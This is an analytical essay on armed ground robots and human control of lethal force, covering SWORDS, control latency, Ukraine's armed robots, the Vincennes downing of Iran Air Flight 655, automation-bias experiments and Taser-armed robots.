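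Shay's remaining argument was about soldiers' professional ethics. Society gives soldiers the right to inflict harm and in exchange they accept exposure to it, so she objected to robots whose only purpose was to remove that exposure. She cited the same 2006 survey that Arkin had used to argue for better-behaved machines, and thought it would be premature to give the soldiers and marines surveyed a tool that put more distance between them and their victims. She added that a 2007 repeat, with 2,279 soldiers in Iraq and 699 in Afghanistan, had found nearly the same results. She also noted that more than 80% of those surveyed in 2006 had been trained in the proper treatment of noncombatants, which suggests that ignorance of the rules was not the main problem.

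Of these arguments, the one about perception depends most on the equipment, and better cameras or a second view from the air could weaken it. No improvement in the camera would weaken the argument about what a robot signals. But that argument is a prediction, and because SWORDS hardly moved, Shay could not check it against the reactions of Iraqis who had met an armed robot.

### Stand-off distance and military culture

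Supporters answered that armed robots save soldiers' lives and give the operator more time. Riggs's commentary *In the U.S. military, cultural, resistance to armed robots* gives the example of a sentry who can let a stranger come only so close before making a life-or-death decision. If the sentry is a robot and the soldier operating it is a kilometre away, the stranger can come much closer before anyone's life is at risk. The operator can use the extra time to try a loudspeaker, a dazzling laser or beanbag rounds.

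Shay and Riggs mostly had different missions in mind. Shay's robot searches a building while its operator crouches outside, distracted and in danger. Riggs's robot stands guard in the open, where a radio link can reach much further. Riggs therefore has the better case at a gate. The operator still sees less through a camera than in person, but a stranger's response to a shouted warning may reveal more about their intentions than a sharper picture would. Inside a house, the operator has less opportunity to wait, and a robot that meets a family in a dark room may give its operator very little information.

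Shay accepted that preventing casualties was desirable, but wrote that "risking civilians in order to save soldiers is unethical". Her objection assumes that the robot increases the risk to civilians. If the extra time prevents more mistakes than the poor view causes, the robot protects both soldiers and civilians, and this objection no longer applies. Neither she nor Riggs had data on how often operators and soldiers misidentify people in the same situation. An experiment with actors and training ammunition could have provided it.

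She also rejected a comparison with the Predator, an armed drone the United States was already using. A Predator can reach people in remote mountains where there are no American troops. A ground robot in 2010 had soldiers a few hundred metres behind it who were quieter than the robot and could usually attack the same target themselves.

Riggs thought the biggest obstacle was cultural, because some decision-makers could not look at a remotely controlled gun without thinking of science fiction. War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, also describes resistance within the Pentagon to uncrewed systems, even when a person controls the use of force. Culture may help explain why the Army did so little after 2010. It explains what happened to SWORDS less well, because officers who had heard that an armed robot moved without a command had a good reason to keep it still.

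### Half a second of delay

Shay's operators had to stay near their robots partly because of latency, the delay before an operator sees what happens at the robot or the robot obeys a command. If a soldier in the United States steers a robot through a tunnel in Afghanistan, each signal travels through a geostationary satellite 22,300 miles above the earth and covers at least 44,600 miles. At 186,000 miles per second, the picture takes about a quarter of a second to reach the operator, and a command to stop takes another quarter of a second to get back.

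*distance covered before the robot obeys = speed × (delay to the operator + time to decide + delay back)*

In Shay's example, the robot moves at 3 feet per second, a slow walk, and the operator decides instantly. With a half-second delay, the robot travels 1.5 feet before it responds. If there is a bomb a foot away when it turns a corner, it will hit the bomb before it can stop. A Predator pilot in Nevada has less trouble with the same delay because mountains are visible from far away.

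Real operators need time to think, and SWORDS could go faster than this. Slides from NDIA, a US defence industry association, give the speed of its Talon base as 7 feet per second. The table adds an invented decision time of one second. It also includes the car from the gate, which moves while the picture travels to the operator and the command travels to the gun.

| What is moving | Speed | Distance with link delay only | Distance with one second to decide |
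|---|---|---|---|
| Shay's robot | 0.9 m/s | 0.5 m | 1.4 m |
| The Talon base at full speed | 2.1 m/s | 1.1 m | 3.2 m |
| The car at the gate | 15 m/s | 7.5 m | 22.5 m |

Delay makes both steering and shooting harder. At Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey, where engineers had helped to develop SWORDS, the Army worked on remotely fired guns for ground vehicles. It held a first gunnery experiment with an uncrewed vehicle at Fort Dix, in the same state, in November 2013. According to *Killer Robots - Army Studies Challenges of Remote Lethality*, technical lead Robert Testa and his team wanted to keep the video delay to at most 250 milliseconds, which is about the point where people begin to notice that the aiming mark lags behind the joystick. Testa said "we don't have a lot of wiggle room", because these guns fire 10 unguided bullets a second, whereas a drone launches a single guided missile.

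Even at the target delay of a quarter of a second, someone running across the street at 3 metres per second is already 75 centimetres from where the screen shows them. An operator can aim ahead of the runner, but that fails if the runner stops. A bystander who steps into the line of fire is a worse problem. With that delay each way, the gun fires five more rounds before it stops if the operator reacts instantly, and 15 if the operator needs a second to react.

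Delay also slows aiming. An operator who moves the joystick and sees no response may push it further and overshoot. It is safer to make a small correction, wait for the picture and correct again. If getting on target takes four corrections, a half-second round trip adds two seconds, which is a large part of the time available to respond when a car is eight seconds away. Testa's 250 milliseconds is the point at which people notice a delay, not when they start to hit the wrong things, so it should not be treated as a safe limit.

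The Picatinny team also built a gun mount that can change ammunition by remote control in about six seconds, including from lethal to non-lethal rounds. At the gate, a change in either direction would use up most of the eight seconds, so the commander would in effect choose between the two remedies and the machine gun when deciding what to load at the start of the shift.

According to Testa, it would have been easy to let the existing guns aim and fire by themselves. The Army kept a person at the controls because of its doctrine and because the sensors and processors of the time gave "little or no assurance" about what the gun would be shooting at.

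### One operator for each robot

Ground robots may keep soldiers out of danger, but the need for human control means they do not free soldiers for other work. In 2010 every ground robot needed its own operator, so Shay pointed out that an army with robots would need at least as many soldiers as one without them, and perhaps more because someone has to repair the robots. A robot that guards a gate around the clock needs three operators a day on eight-hour shifts, the same number of people as keeping one human sentry there. A MAARS battery lasts 8 to 12 hours in use, so someone also has to go out to change or charge it.

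Giving each operator several robots, the obvious remedy, undermines the protection that the operator is supposed to provide. If two cars approach two gates at once, the operator spends four seconds judging the first before considering the second. Responding to the second car then takes 11 seconds instead of 7, but the car arrives after 8. The operator could save time by approving whatever the software suggests, but human control would then have little effect.

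Progress towards having one operator control several robots has been slow even in the air, where there are fewer obstacles. According to Breaking Defense (2026), a US Army brigade that practised breaching enemy defences with small drones still needed one operator per drone. Its officers wanted one soldier to operate between 5 and 30, but an attempt with three "didn't work that well". Ukrainian operators have managed several machines at once in at least one operation, an all-robot assault described in the US Army publication Red Diamond (2025), which credits extensive rehearsals. Mud stopped two of the machines, and Russian fire destroyed none.

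### Armed ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine has since used armed ground robots on a much larger scale than SWORDS, but people still fire the robots' weapons. *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post in September 2026, described operators from a unit called NC13 in a command centre in the Kharkiv region. With controllers in their hands, they watched a black-and-white video feed and fired a robot's machine gun at a line of trees.

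The link is often Starlink, a satellite internet service. According to *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026), it keeps operators connected for far longer than ordinary radio, which is easier to jam. Starlink's satellites orbit only a few hundred kilometres up, so the distance adds a delay of a few thousandths of a second, compared with a quarter of a second for Shay's satellite. Routing and video processing add further delay. If the robot has a clear view of the sky, the operator can also work from beyond radio range, which removes much of the personal danger that Shay thought would distract people.

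Range now depends more on how far the robot can get. 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site, describes heavy drones that drop ground robots more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines, where the robots travel autonomously to their assigned targets. In an ordinary firefight, the weapon limits the range, and one of the grenade launchers that Ukraine mounts on robots can reach 2,200 metres.

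The reported results are mixed:

- North of Dobropillya, three aerial drones and two ground robots with heavy machine guns killed a squad of five Russian soldiers who had hidden in some buildings, according to Noone. If each machine had one operator, it took five people to kill five.
- A single robot with a heavy machine gun held a position for 45 days, apparently in two-day stints, as Amir (2026) reported in *Not 300 but almost*.
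- Near Lyman in November 2026, 28 robots attacked Russian positions without any infantry. 24 Канал lists 18 with anti-tank weapons, two with automatic grenade launchers and eight that carried explosives to blow up in the trenches. Russian sources said that their drones had stopped the attack, and Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, agreed that the Russian drones won.

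24 Канал called the Lyman attack the first in history to use only robots, although Red Diamond had described an all-robot assault more than a year earlier. Many such claims come from the units involved or from Ukrainian state media, so they need some caution. The totals can also mislead. *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, published by the state outlet UNITED24 Media, counts supply runs and evacuations as well as combat. The commander of NC13 said that robots had replaced about 6,000 infantrymen during an offensive in September and October, mainly by carrying supplies and the wounded. This spared those soldiers the most dangerous work, but the figure does not account for the people who operated and repaired the robots.

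At least two Russian soldiers have surrendered to NC13's robots, its deputy commander told Reuters. This is some evidence in favour of a human operator, who has to recognise raised hands and hold fire, and can risk doing so because a trick would endanger only the robot. But two surrenders are few, and they would be easier to interpret alongside a count of soldiers who tried to surrender and were shot. A robot also cannot clear a building or a trench as infantry can, although this was one of the jobs the inventors of SWORDS intended it to do.

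Ukraine's experience is less directly relevant to civilians. Its armed robots mostly fight soldiers along a front line, where a moving figure is much more likely to be an enemy than a driver at a gate would be. The operators can also check what they see against an aerial drone's view, which Shay's soldier outside a building did not have. Both differences should reduce mistakes, so a low error rate in Ukraine would not guarantee a low error rate in a town. The satellite link is also vulnerable, and if Russia learns to block it cheaply, Ukraine may give the robots more autonomy.

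One encounter with a civilian complicates Shay's view of how robots look to local people. *Wild Video Shows Ukrainian Troops Evacuate Babushka With a Military Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 Antonina Horuzha, aged 77, was trying to leave the ruins of Lyman on foot when a remotely guided robot drove up and carried her out. She had thought she would die among the trees. She is unlikely to have seen the machine as a sign that soldiers did not value her life. But it belonged to her own country's army and had come to rescue her, whereas Shay was writing about foreign robots that shoot. Even so, the operators had expected her to fear it and had attached a scrap of blanket with the message "grandma, sit down".

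## The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655

SWORDS never fired in combat, so its operators never had to decide whether a stranger was an enemy, but the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes did. On 3 July 1988, near the end of the Iran–Iraq war, the crew mistook an aircraft over the Strait of Hormuz for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles at it. The aircraft was an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and all 290 people on board died. The ship's Aegis weapon system linked its radar, computers and missiles, but the missiles launched only after the captain, Will Rogers, turned a firing key.

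Hilliker primarily blames Aegis, which he says identified the airliner as an F-14 and recommended attacking it. In his view, the crew didn't question this because the automation was so advanced. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team came close to the opposite conclusion in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). They used the ship's data tapes to work out second by second what the radar had measured, and compared this with what the crew remembered.

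### Seven minutes over the Gulf

The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off. The gunboats had fired at the ship's helicopter, and at 06:43 UTC (10:13 in Iran) the Vincennes began shelling them. The airliner left Bandar Abbas 27 minutes late. The Iranian air force also used the airport and had recently moved F-14s there. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the USS Stark by mistake in 1987, American commanders had also told their captains that they did not have to wait to be fired on before shooting.

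The table follows the investigation's timeline, with distances in nautical miles.

| Time (UTC) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported | What the commanders decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New contact 47 miles away, sending a civilian code | "Unknown, assumed enemy" | |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | | The crew starts radio warnings |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, civilian code only | A military code, so possibly an F-14 | |
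| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | An F-14, though one officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft | Rogers raises a hand to acknowledge the officer. The admiral in Bahrain agrees to an attack at 20 miles but wants a warning first |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | One operator later recalls reporting a descent | Rogers holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, 371 knots | Descending and speeding up | Rogers decides to fire |
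| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, 385 knots | Several operators later recall about 7,800 feet | Rogers turns the key, and the missiles hit at 13,500 feet |

Rogers had known about the aircraft for roughly four minutes and had given most of his attention to the gunboats. Holding fire at 20 miles gained him about a minute and a half, because the airliner was covering some six miles a minute. Extra time helps an operator at a gate who keeps learning more about an approaching car. On the Vincennes it made things worse, because the altitudes that reached Rogers were correct until the airliner was about 15 miles away, and the false reports of a dive came after that.

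### A misattributed code and a misread altitude

The F-14 label came from a code wrongly attributed to the airliner. To identify an aircraft, a warship can send it a radio signal, and the aircraft's transponder replies with a numerical code. The airliner replied only in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. But the ship's identification supervisor saw a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

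When the airliner took off, the supervisor had set the receiver to pick up replies from the area around Bandar Abbas. The setting did not follow the target automatically, and it stayed on that area for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Atmospheric conditions carried radio signals unusually far that day, so the military code probably came from an aircraft parked at the airport.

Aegis's computers never attached the military code to the airliner. A crew member added the F-14 label to the large screen. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types, and said this was "still a matter for human judgment".

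The false altitude reports came from a petty officer who called out at every opportunity that the aircraft was descending, and who was yelling by the end. The petty officer's console would have shown a steady climb. Fogarty's team thought the petty officer might have confused altitude with distance, which was decreasing. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone already convinced of an attack unconsciously distorts new data to fit that belief. The air-defence officer who advised Rogers passed on the reports without checking his own console, and later explained that he "had no reason to doubt them".

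Several of the crew remembered seeing an altitude of 7,800 feet, and one said he couldn't get the number out of his mind. The investigators found the same number on the tapes, but it was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as the plane fell towards the sea.

The equipment still made these mistakes easier. The large screens that Rogers watched could not show altitude, so he depended on others to tell him. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and Fogarty wanted the receiver to follow its target automatically. Aegis had also changed the airliner's track number during the flight. At 06:52 an operator called up the old number for five seconds and got a different aircraft, 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported that the airliner was flying at 445 knots, when its speed was about 380. The similarity between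 the 445 and 448 figures may be a coincidence, and the investigators ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link between ships.

The American military was investigating itself, so there is reason for caution about its opinions on blame. Its measurements are harder to dismiss, because the crew of a second ship, the frigate USS Sides, also saw the aircraft climbing and a civilian code. Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought that the last report of a dive "may have been pivotal", but Crowe doubted that it was decisive. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from Aegis.

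### Four people and one mistaken report

If Hilliker were right about the cause, the Navy should have taught its crews to be more suspicious of their computers. On the Vincennes that could have made things worse, because the crew needed to look at the correct altitude, which the computer had. For an operator at a gate, the equivalent precaution is to check a colleague's warning against the camera picture before firing.

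The case also shows how little protection several human approvals can give. The petty officer reported to the air-defence officer, who advised Rogers, who asked the admiral. Any of the four could have stopped the attack. But the admiral had no live data from the ship and couldn't check whether the aircraft was an F-14, and neither Rogers nor the air-defence officer checked the reports against a console. If each person had an even and independent chance of noticing the mistake, the chance that all four would miss it would have been about 6%. The actual chance was far higher because they all relied on the same reports.

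The crew of the Sides, about 18 miles away, assessed the aircraft independently, and some of them thought it was carrying pilgrims to Mecca. The captain judged that the aircraft was no threat to his ship, partly because of how far away it would pass and partly because F-14s had little ability to attack ships. The published timeline does not record anyone telling the Vincennes that the aircraft might be an airliner.

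If Aegis had been firing by itself, its rules would have determined whether it spared the airliner. It would still have shot the plane down if it had been set to attack anything unidentified that flew towards the ship and ignored warnings. A rule to spare climbing aircraft with civilian codes would have saved the people on board, but it would also have made it easy for attackers to pass as airliners, and American forces had seen Iranian military aircraft use civilian codes and airline routes. Crowe thought that even without the F-14 label, Rogers would have been obliged to treat the aircraft as a possible attacker.

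Better warnings might have helped more than another approval. The Vincennes sent five warnings on a military distress frequency and three on the civilian one, where the Sides sent a fourth, but the airliner's pilot was probably too busy to monitor the civilian frequency. Even a pilot who was listening might not have known which aircraft the Vincennes meant, because its messages gave a course and speed but not the aircraft's transponder code. Fogarty recommended including the code. He also recommended that airliners climb to at least 25,000 feet over land before crossing the Gulf, which would have made them much easier to tell from attackers.

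### How the American account changed

At 07:19 the crew of the Vincennes reported that they had shot down an F-14. That afternoon the American task force reported that Flight 655 was overdue at Dubai, but the crew's next report still described an aircraft descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots and transmitting a military code. Officials in Washington therefore got their first account of the event from the crew that had mistaken the airliner for a fighter.

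The Pentagon first said that the airliner had been as much as 5 miles outside its flight corridor. Its spokesman backed away from this claim within a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Aegis Malfunctioned a Month Before Iran Air Disaster*. The airliner had been inside the 20-mile-wide corridor, 3.4 nautical miles from its centre. The article also reported that sailors had repaired an Aegis fault on the ship in June. For several weeks, people suspected that Aegis was at fault. Time's *blaming men not machines* reported that the blame shifted to the system's operators after the investigation's findings leaked.

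The Navy's analysts had sent preliminary results from the tapes on 8 July, but the government did not publish the findings until 19 August. By then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the United States had apologised and promised to offer the families compensation, while Iran accused it of shooting down the airliner on purpose. The investigators rejected that charge and said Iran shared responsibility for letting an airliner fly into a battle. They recommended no discipline for anyone, but Crist had sent the air-defence officer a letter of censure, which the defence secretary ordered withdrawn.

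Another part of the American account proved wrong. The crew had said in radio warnings that the ship was in international waters, but ADST, an oral history organisation for American diplomats, places it in Iranian waters, where it was chasing the gunboats.

Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice in 1989. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims and expressed deep regret, without accepting legal liability. Iranian officials still hold ceremonies at sea on the anniversary. In January 2020, when Donald Trump threatened to strike 52 Iranian sites, President Hassan Rouhani replied that anyone who mentioned the number 52 should also remember 290, the number of people killed on Flight 655. Two days later, Iran's air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran and killed 176 people, and Iran denied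 responsibility for three days.

Hilliker expects human approval to limit the damage that a wrongful killing does to public support. A human decided to fire on Flight 655, and the grievance has still lasted for decades. That may even have strengthened Iran's accusation that the killing was deliberate, because people find it easier to believe that a captain meant to kill than that a computer did. No autonomous Aegis has shot down an airliner, so nobody can say whether that would have been worse. The first false statements probably did damage too, and a government can avoid those by waiting for the data.

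### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. The opposite error is to disregard a machine that is right. One form of this is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to trust software even when it performs well. The Vincennes crew disregarded correct data from Aegis because they trusted one another and didn't look at it, but there is little sign that they distrusted the system.

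A human check has to avoid both errors. Suppose a machine sorts people into attackers and civilians, and a person can overrule it. The person improves its accuracy only if

*share of wrong calls × chance of overruling a wrong call > share of right calls × chance of overruling a right call*

If the machine is right 95% of the time, an operator must be more than 19 times as likely to overrule a wrong call as a right one to improve on its accuracy. An operator who overrules 3% of the right calls, for example, must also overrule more than 57% of the wrong ones. This gets harder as the machine gets better, but an operator can still save civilians by overruling mainly in one direction, from "attacker" to "civilian".

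The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, fits Hilliker's description better than Aegis does. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile diving towards the battery, and the soldiers had about a minute to respond. On 2 April another Patriot unit killed the pilot of an American F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile. Between the two incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to the plane. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot had operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriots engaged only nine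 Iraqi missiles, so even a rare misclassification was likely to endanger a friendly crew.

### Experiments with advice about killing

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily a machine can change someone's mind about a target. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but the participants did not know that its advice was random.

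| | Experiment 1: 135 people in a laboratory | Experiment 2: 423 people online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed the decision on whether to fire when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

Random disagreement is right only when the person's first answer was wrong, which would be about 28% of the time in the first experiment and 35% in the second. People changed their answers about twice as often as that. The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than its projection on a screen, and in the second experiment people changed 65% of their answers when even a plain machine disagreed with them through a text box.

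The participants had some excuse. They were unsure of their memory, they never found out whether they had been right, and those in the second experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. They were also not soldiers, and the memory game is nothing like real targeting, as Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge. Their reversals leaned towards caution, since they were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian".

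To reduce overtrust, the researchers suggest giving people time to deliberate before the advice appears, or showing the advice only on request. Deliberation might help, but it would have to involve more than writing down a first answer, because everyone in these experiments had already done that and most still deferred to the advice.

Training may also affect how much operators trust a targeting system. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an identification task with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which then levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introduction to a targeting system might therefore make operators more credulous than no training would. The sample represented the general public, however,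 and military training could have a different effect. Participants' answers also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as highly competent, so a manufacturer's claims could influence how carefully an operator checks a system's advice.

Neither the drone experiments nor the deaths on Flight 655 show that people defer to machines more than to other people. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) directly compared how people respond to advice from a robot and from a human. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked on command exercises with an adviser, a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. They then had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war, on a scale with five options. When the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant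 sacrificing all the civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human.

The adviser then recommended the reverse, protecting civilians at the soldiers' expense. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again, and about half of the 30 returned to their original answer. The question was about values, so the result is weak evidence of how well an operator would spot a misidentified driver. The study also had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, and some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. But almost as many cadets changed their answer the second time as the first, which fits what happened on the Vincennes, where the trusted adviser was a colleague. Tossell and colleagues recommend showing competing considerations at the same time, which would at least keep the most recent advice from deciding the answer.

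### Ramos's case for human judgement

In 2009, Ramos gave an order that wounded two of his fellow Rangers. His platoon was 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Like Rogers, he trusted the people whose reports he acted on. Although this experience gives him more reason than most to doubt human judgement, he still wants a person to make such decisions in close combat.

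He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, where little can confuse a sensor. But on a street in a war, someone at an upstairs window could be hanging out laundry or preparing to fire, and soldiers work out which from the context and the person's behaviour. He thinks software compares pixels with patterns it has learned and produces a probability, which is not the same as judgement. He disagrees with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and others who expect more data and computing power to close the gap between the two.

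Flight 655 does not fit neatly into Ramos's distinction between sky and street. The airliner was flying in structured airspace, and the radar measured its position accurately. The decision was difficult because civilians and possible attackers were using the same sky, with 18 airline routes covering at least half of the Gulf's navigable waters. If mixing civilians and attackers makes these decisions hard, Ramos's argument for human judgement should extend to busy airspace, but in this case people misjudged the aircraft's intentions.

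His argument also doesn't settle whether soldiers or machines would make fewer mistakes. A machine could shoot fewer people at windows than an exhausted platoon does, even if it didn't understand what laundry is. To find out, someone would have to test soldiers and software on the same scenes and count the errors of each, including attackers they failed to stop.

Another reason to keep a person in charge is that a person can take responsibility. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. No machine could have done this in a way that meant anything to the wounded. Human control makes such responsibility possible but does not guarantee it, as the withdrawn letter of censure after Flight 655 shows.

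Ramos does want software that flags contradictions in the evidence, and it might have saved the airliner. A warning on the large screen would have shown that the aircraft was climbing, contrary to the petty officer's report, while Rogers still had time to hold fire. The warning would have been trustworthy because radar measures altitude well. A warning that a driver at a gate looks hostile would rest on much weaker evidence, and the drone experiments suggest that many operators would follow it anyway.

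## Robots and drones armed with Tasers

If neither people nor machines can reliably tell a harmless stranger from an attacker, a weapon that seldom kills would make their mistakes easier to survive. Hilliker's one line about Tasers is based on this reasoning, but it does not address whether a Taser would stop an attacker. American police shock tens of thousands of people a year with Tasers, and their records give a fair idea of how well the weapons do this.

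### How a Taser stops a person

A Taser uses compressed gas to fire barbed darts that trail thin wires back to the weapon. Two darts in the same person complete a circuit, and pulses of current lock the muscles for a few seconds. Someone has to disarm and handcuff the person in that time.

A Taser works only if several conditions are met, according to *When Tasers Fail* (2019), an investigation by Gilbert, Caputo and Hing for the American broadcaster APM. Both darts must hit, and each must end up within about an inch of the skin, so a heavy coat can stop the weapon from working. The darts must also land at least 12 inches (30 cm) apart, or the current passes through too little muscle. Even then, the person may pull out a dart or break a wire.

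Older models fire both darts at once at a fixed angle, so the gap between them grows with distance:

*spread = distance × tan(angle between the darts)*

Several popular models fire their two darts 8 degrees apart, which puts the darts a foot apart after about 7 feet. The gap grows to three and a half feet at 25 feet, the range that the manufacturer, Axon (2024), gives for its older models. At that distance, if the upper dart hits the chest, the lower one arrives near the ankle and could easily miss. Police in New York and Fort Worth fired about three-quarters of their shots from 7 feet or less, where an 8-degree spread leaves the darts too close together.

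The user of a TASER 10, released in 2023, aims each of its ten darts separately, so there is no fixed angle between them. Any two that connect can deliver the shock. Axon's product sheet *TASER 10* (2023) gives a maximum range of 45 feet (13.7 metres) and up to nine chances to connect. According to the trade site Police1, the new model works at 1,000 volts, compared with 50,000 for older ones, so the current can't jump through clothing and the darts must pierce the skin.

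PA Consulting wrote a report for the British government on bench tests of the weapon. The wires held at distances of up to 15 metres. In the tests, 99.4% of darts went through denim, T-shirts and hoodies, and 88% went through layers that included a thick padded jacket. At that lower rate, two darts would both get through about 77% of the time, and at least two out of three would get through 96% of the time. These figures assume that every dart hits, which is less likely against someone running than in a bench test. The College of Policing says British officers will train to use the weapon from up to 10 metres.

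An infantry rifle can hit a person at 300 metres or more, over 20 times the Taser's maximum range of 13.7 metres. Someone running at 5 metres per second covers 13.7 metres in under three seconds, and the car at the gate would cover it in under one.

### Success rates in police records

Gilbert and colleagues obtained usable data from 12 large American police departments, which together had used Tasers more than 30,000 times. The share of uses that officers rated effective ranged from 54.7% in Indianapolis to 79.5% in El Paso, and was below 70% in seven of the departments. In 2015 Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, had put the figure at 80 to 95%.

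Los Angeles police calculate their Taser success rate from every trigger pull, whereas New York police count each officer's Taser once per incident. If an officer fires three times and only the last shock works, the success rate is 33% in Los Angeles and 100% in New York. This could explain much of the difference between Los Angeles's 57.1% and New York's 77.4%. If each pull had an independent 57% chance of working, at least one of two pulls would work 82% of the time. Real pulls are not fully independent, because a coat that stops the first pair of darts may also stop the second.

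Axon objects that the data may leave out people who surrendered as soon as they saw the weapon. That omission would matter to a police chief who wants to know how often carrying a Taser ends a confrontation. But an army that needs to stop a determined attacker should look at what happens after the weapon is fired, because people who surrender at the sight of it are easier to stop.

Comparing models within one city avoids most of the counting problem. From 2009, Axon sold models with roughly half the electrical charge of their predecessor. The weaker models were 6 to 7 percentage points less effective in New York, Los Angeles and Houston, over nearly 14,900 uses. Axon says its tests found them just as effective, but the only public study supporting this tested four volunteers, with two shocks each. All of these records are older than TASER 10, whose extra darts may make it more effective.

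### Deaths from the shock and deaths after a failure

*Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), a report by former members of the company's ethics board, says that the vast majority of people shocked by a Taser have minor injuries or none, but that some suffer head injuries or broken bones and a few die. It is often hard to establish whether the shock caused a death, because the person may also have fought with officers, taken drugs or had a weak heart.

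The dispute has mostly taken place in court. In 2011 Axon, then called Taser International, was fighting 55 lawsuits over deaths and injuries. It advertised its weaker models as having a "significantly improved safety margin", and by 2019 only eight suits were active. The weaker models may have been safer, but Axon had also added new warnings to its products, which may have made it harder to sue. If the lower charge did prevent deaths, it probably also made the weapons fail more often.

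People can also die after a Taser fails. Gilbert and colleagues found 258 cases between 2015 and 2017 in which American police shot someone dead after a Taser had failed to subdue them. If police used Tasers 50,000 times a year, about one use in 580 would have ended this way. The simple model of deaths and setbacks omits these deaths because bullets caused them.

One of the 258 was Phil Grenon, a mentally ill man of 76 who was alone in his apartment in Burlington, Vermont, hiding in the shower with a knife in each hand. After police had waited almost four hours, an officer fired a Taser at him from 3 or 4 feet away, but that model needed about 9 feet. Grenon pulled out the darts and went for the officers. A second officer's Taser had no effect, and a third officer shot him. If the police had put a robot in the bathroom doorway, they could have let him attack it.

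In 106 of the cases, the person became more violent after the shock. This is especially dangerous at a gate with soldiers behind the robot. If a Taser hurts a harmless man but doesn't disable him, he may scream, tear at the wires or run the wrong way, which will make him look more like an attacker.

### From the PackBot to Axon's drone

The idea of arming a robot with a Taser predates Hilliker's paper. In June 2007, iRobot, which made the PackBot robots used against roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan, announced an alliance with Taser International (iRobot, 2007). The two companies had built a working prototype, a small tracked PackBot with a Taser, and planned to show it at a conference in Chicago that July. An iRobot executive told the Sun Journal that a human would make the decisions and that the robot could not use force on its own. Police Magazine reported that Taser's chairman was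 less strict, calling the combination of Tasers with "remotely controlled or autonomous" robots a natural fit.

Bielat, a Marine reserve officer, made the military case for such a robot in an interview quoted in Hot Air's *Military robotics makers see a future for armed police robots*. He said that a Marine often can't use a Taser without being willing to get shot, but a robot could.

Axon returned to the idea in 2021 with ION, a Taser module for drones and robots. Its ethics board spent more than a year on the proposal and judged it by its most promising use, against an armed person whom officers could not safely approach and might otherwise shoot from a distance. The board designed a trial with strict safeguards, but in 2022 voted eight to four against holding it. The majority doubted that police departments would enforce the rules. The other four thought a trial in a few cities was worth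 the risk because American police were killing more than 1,000 people a year.

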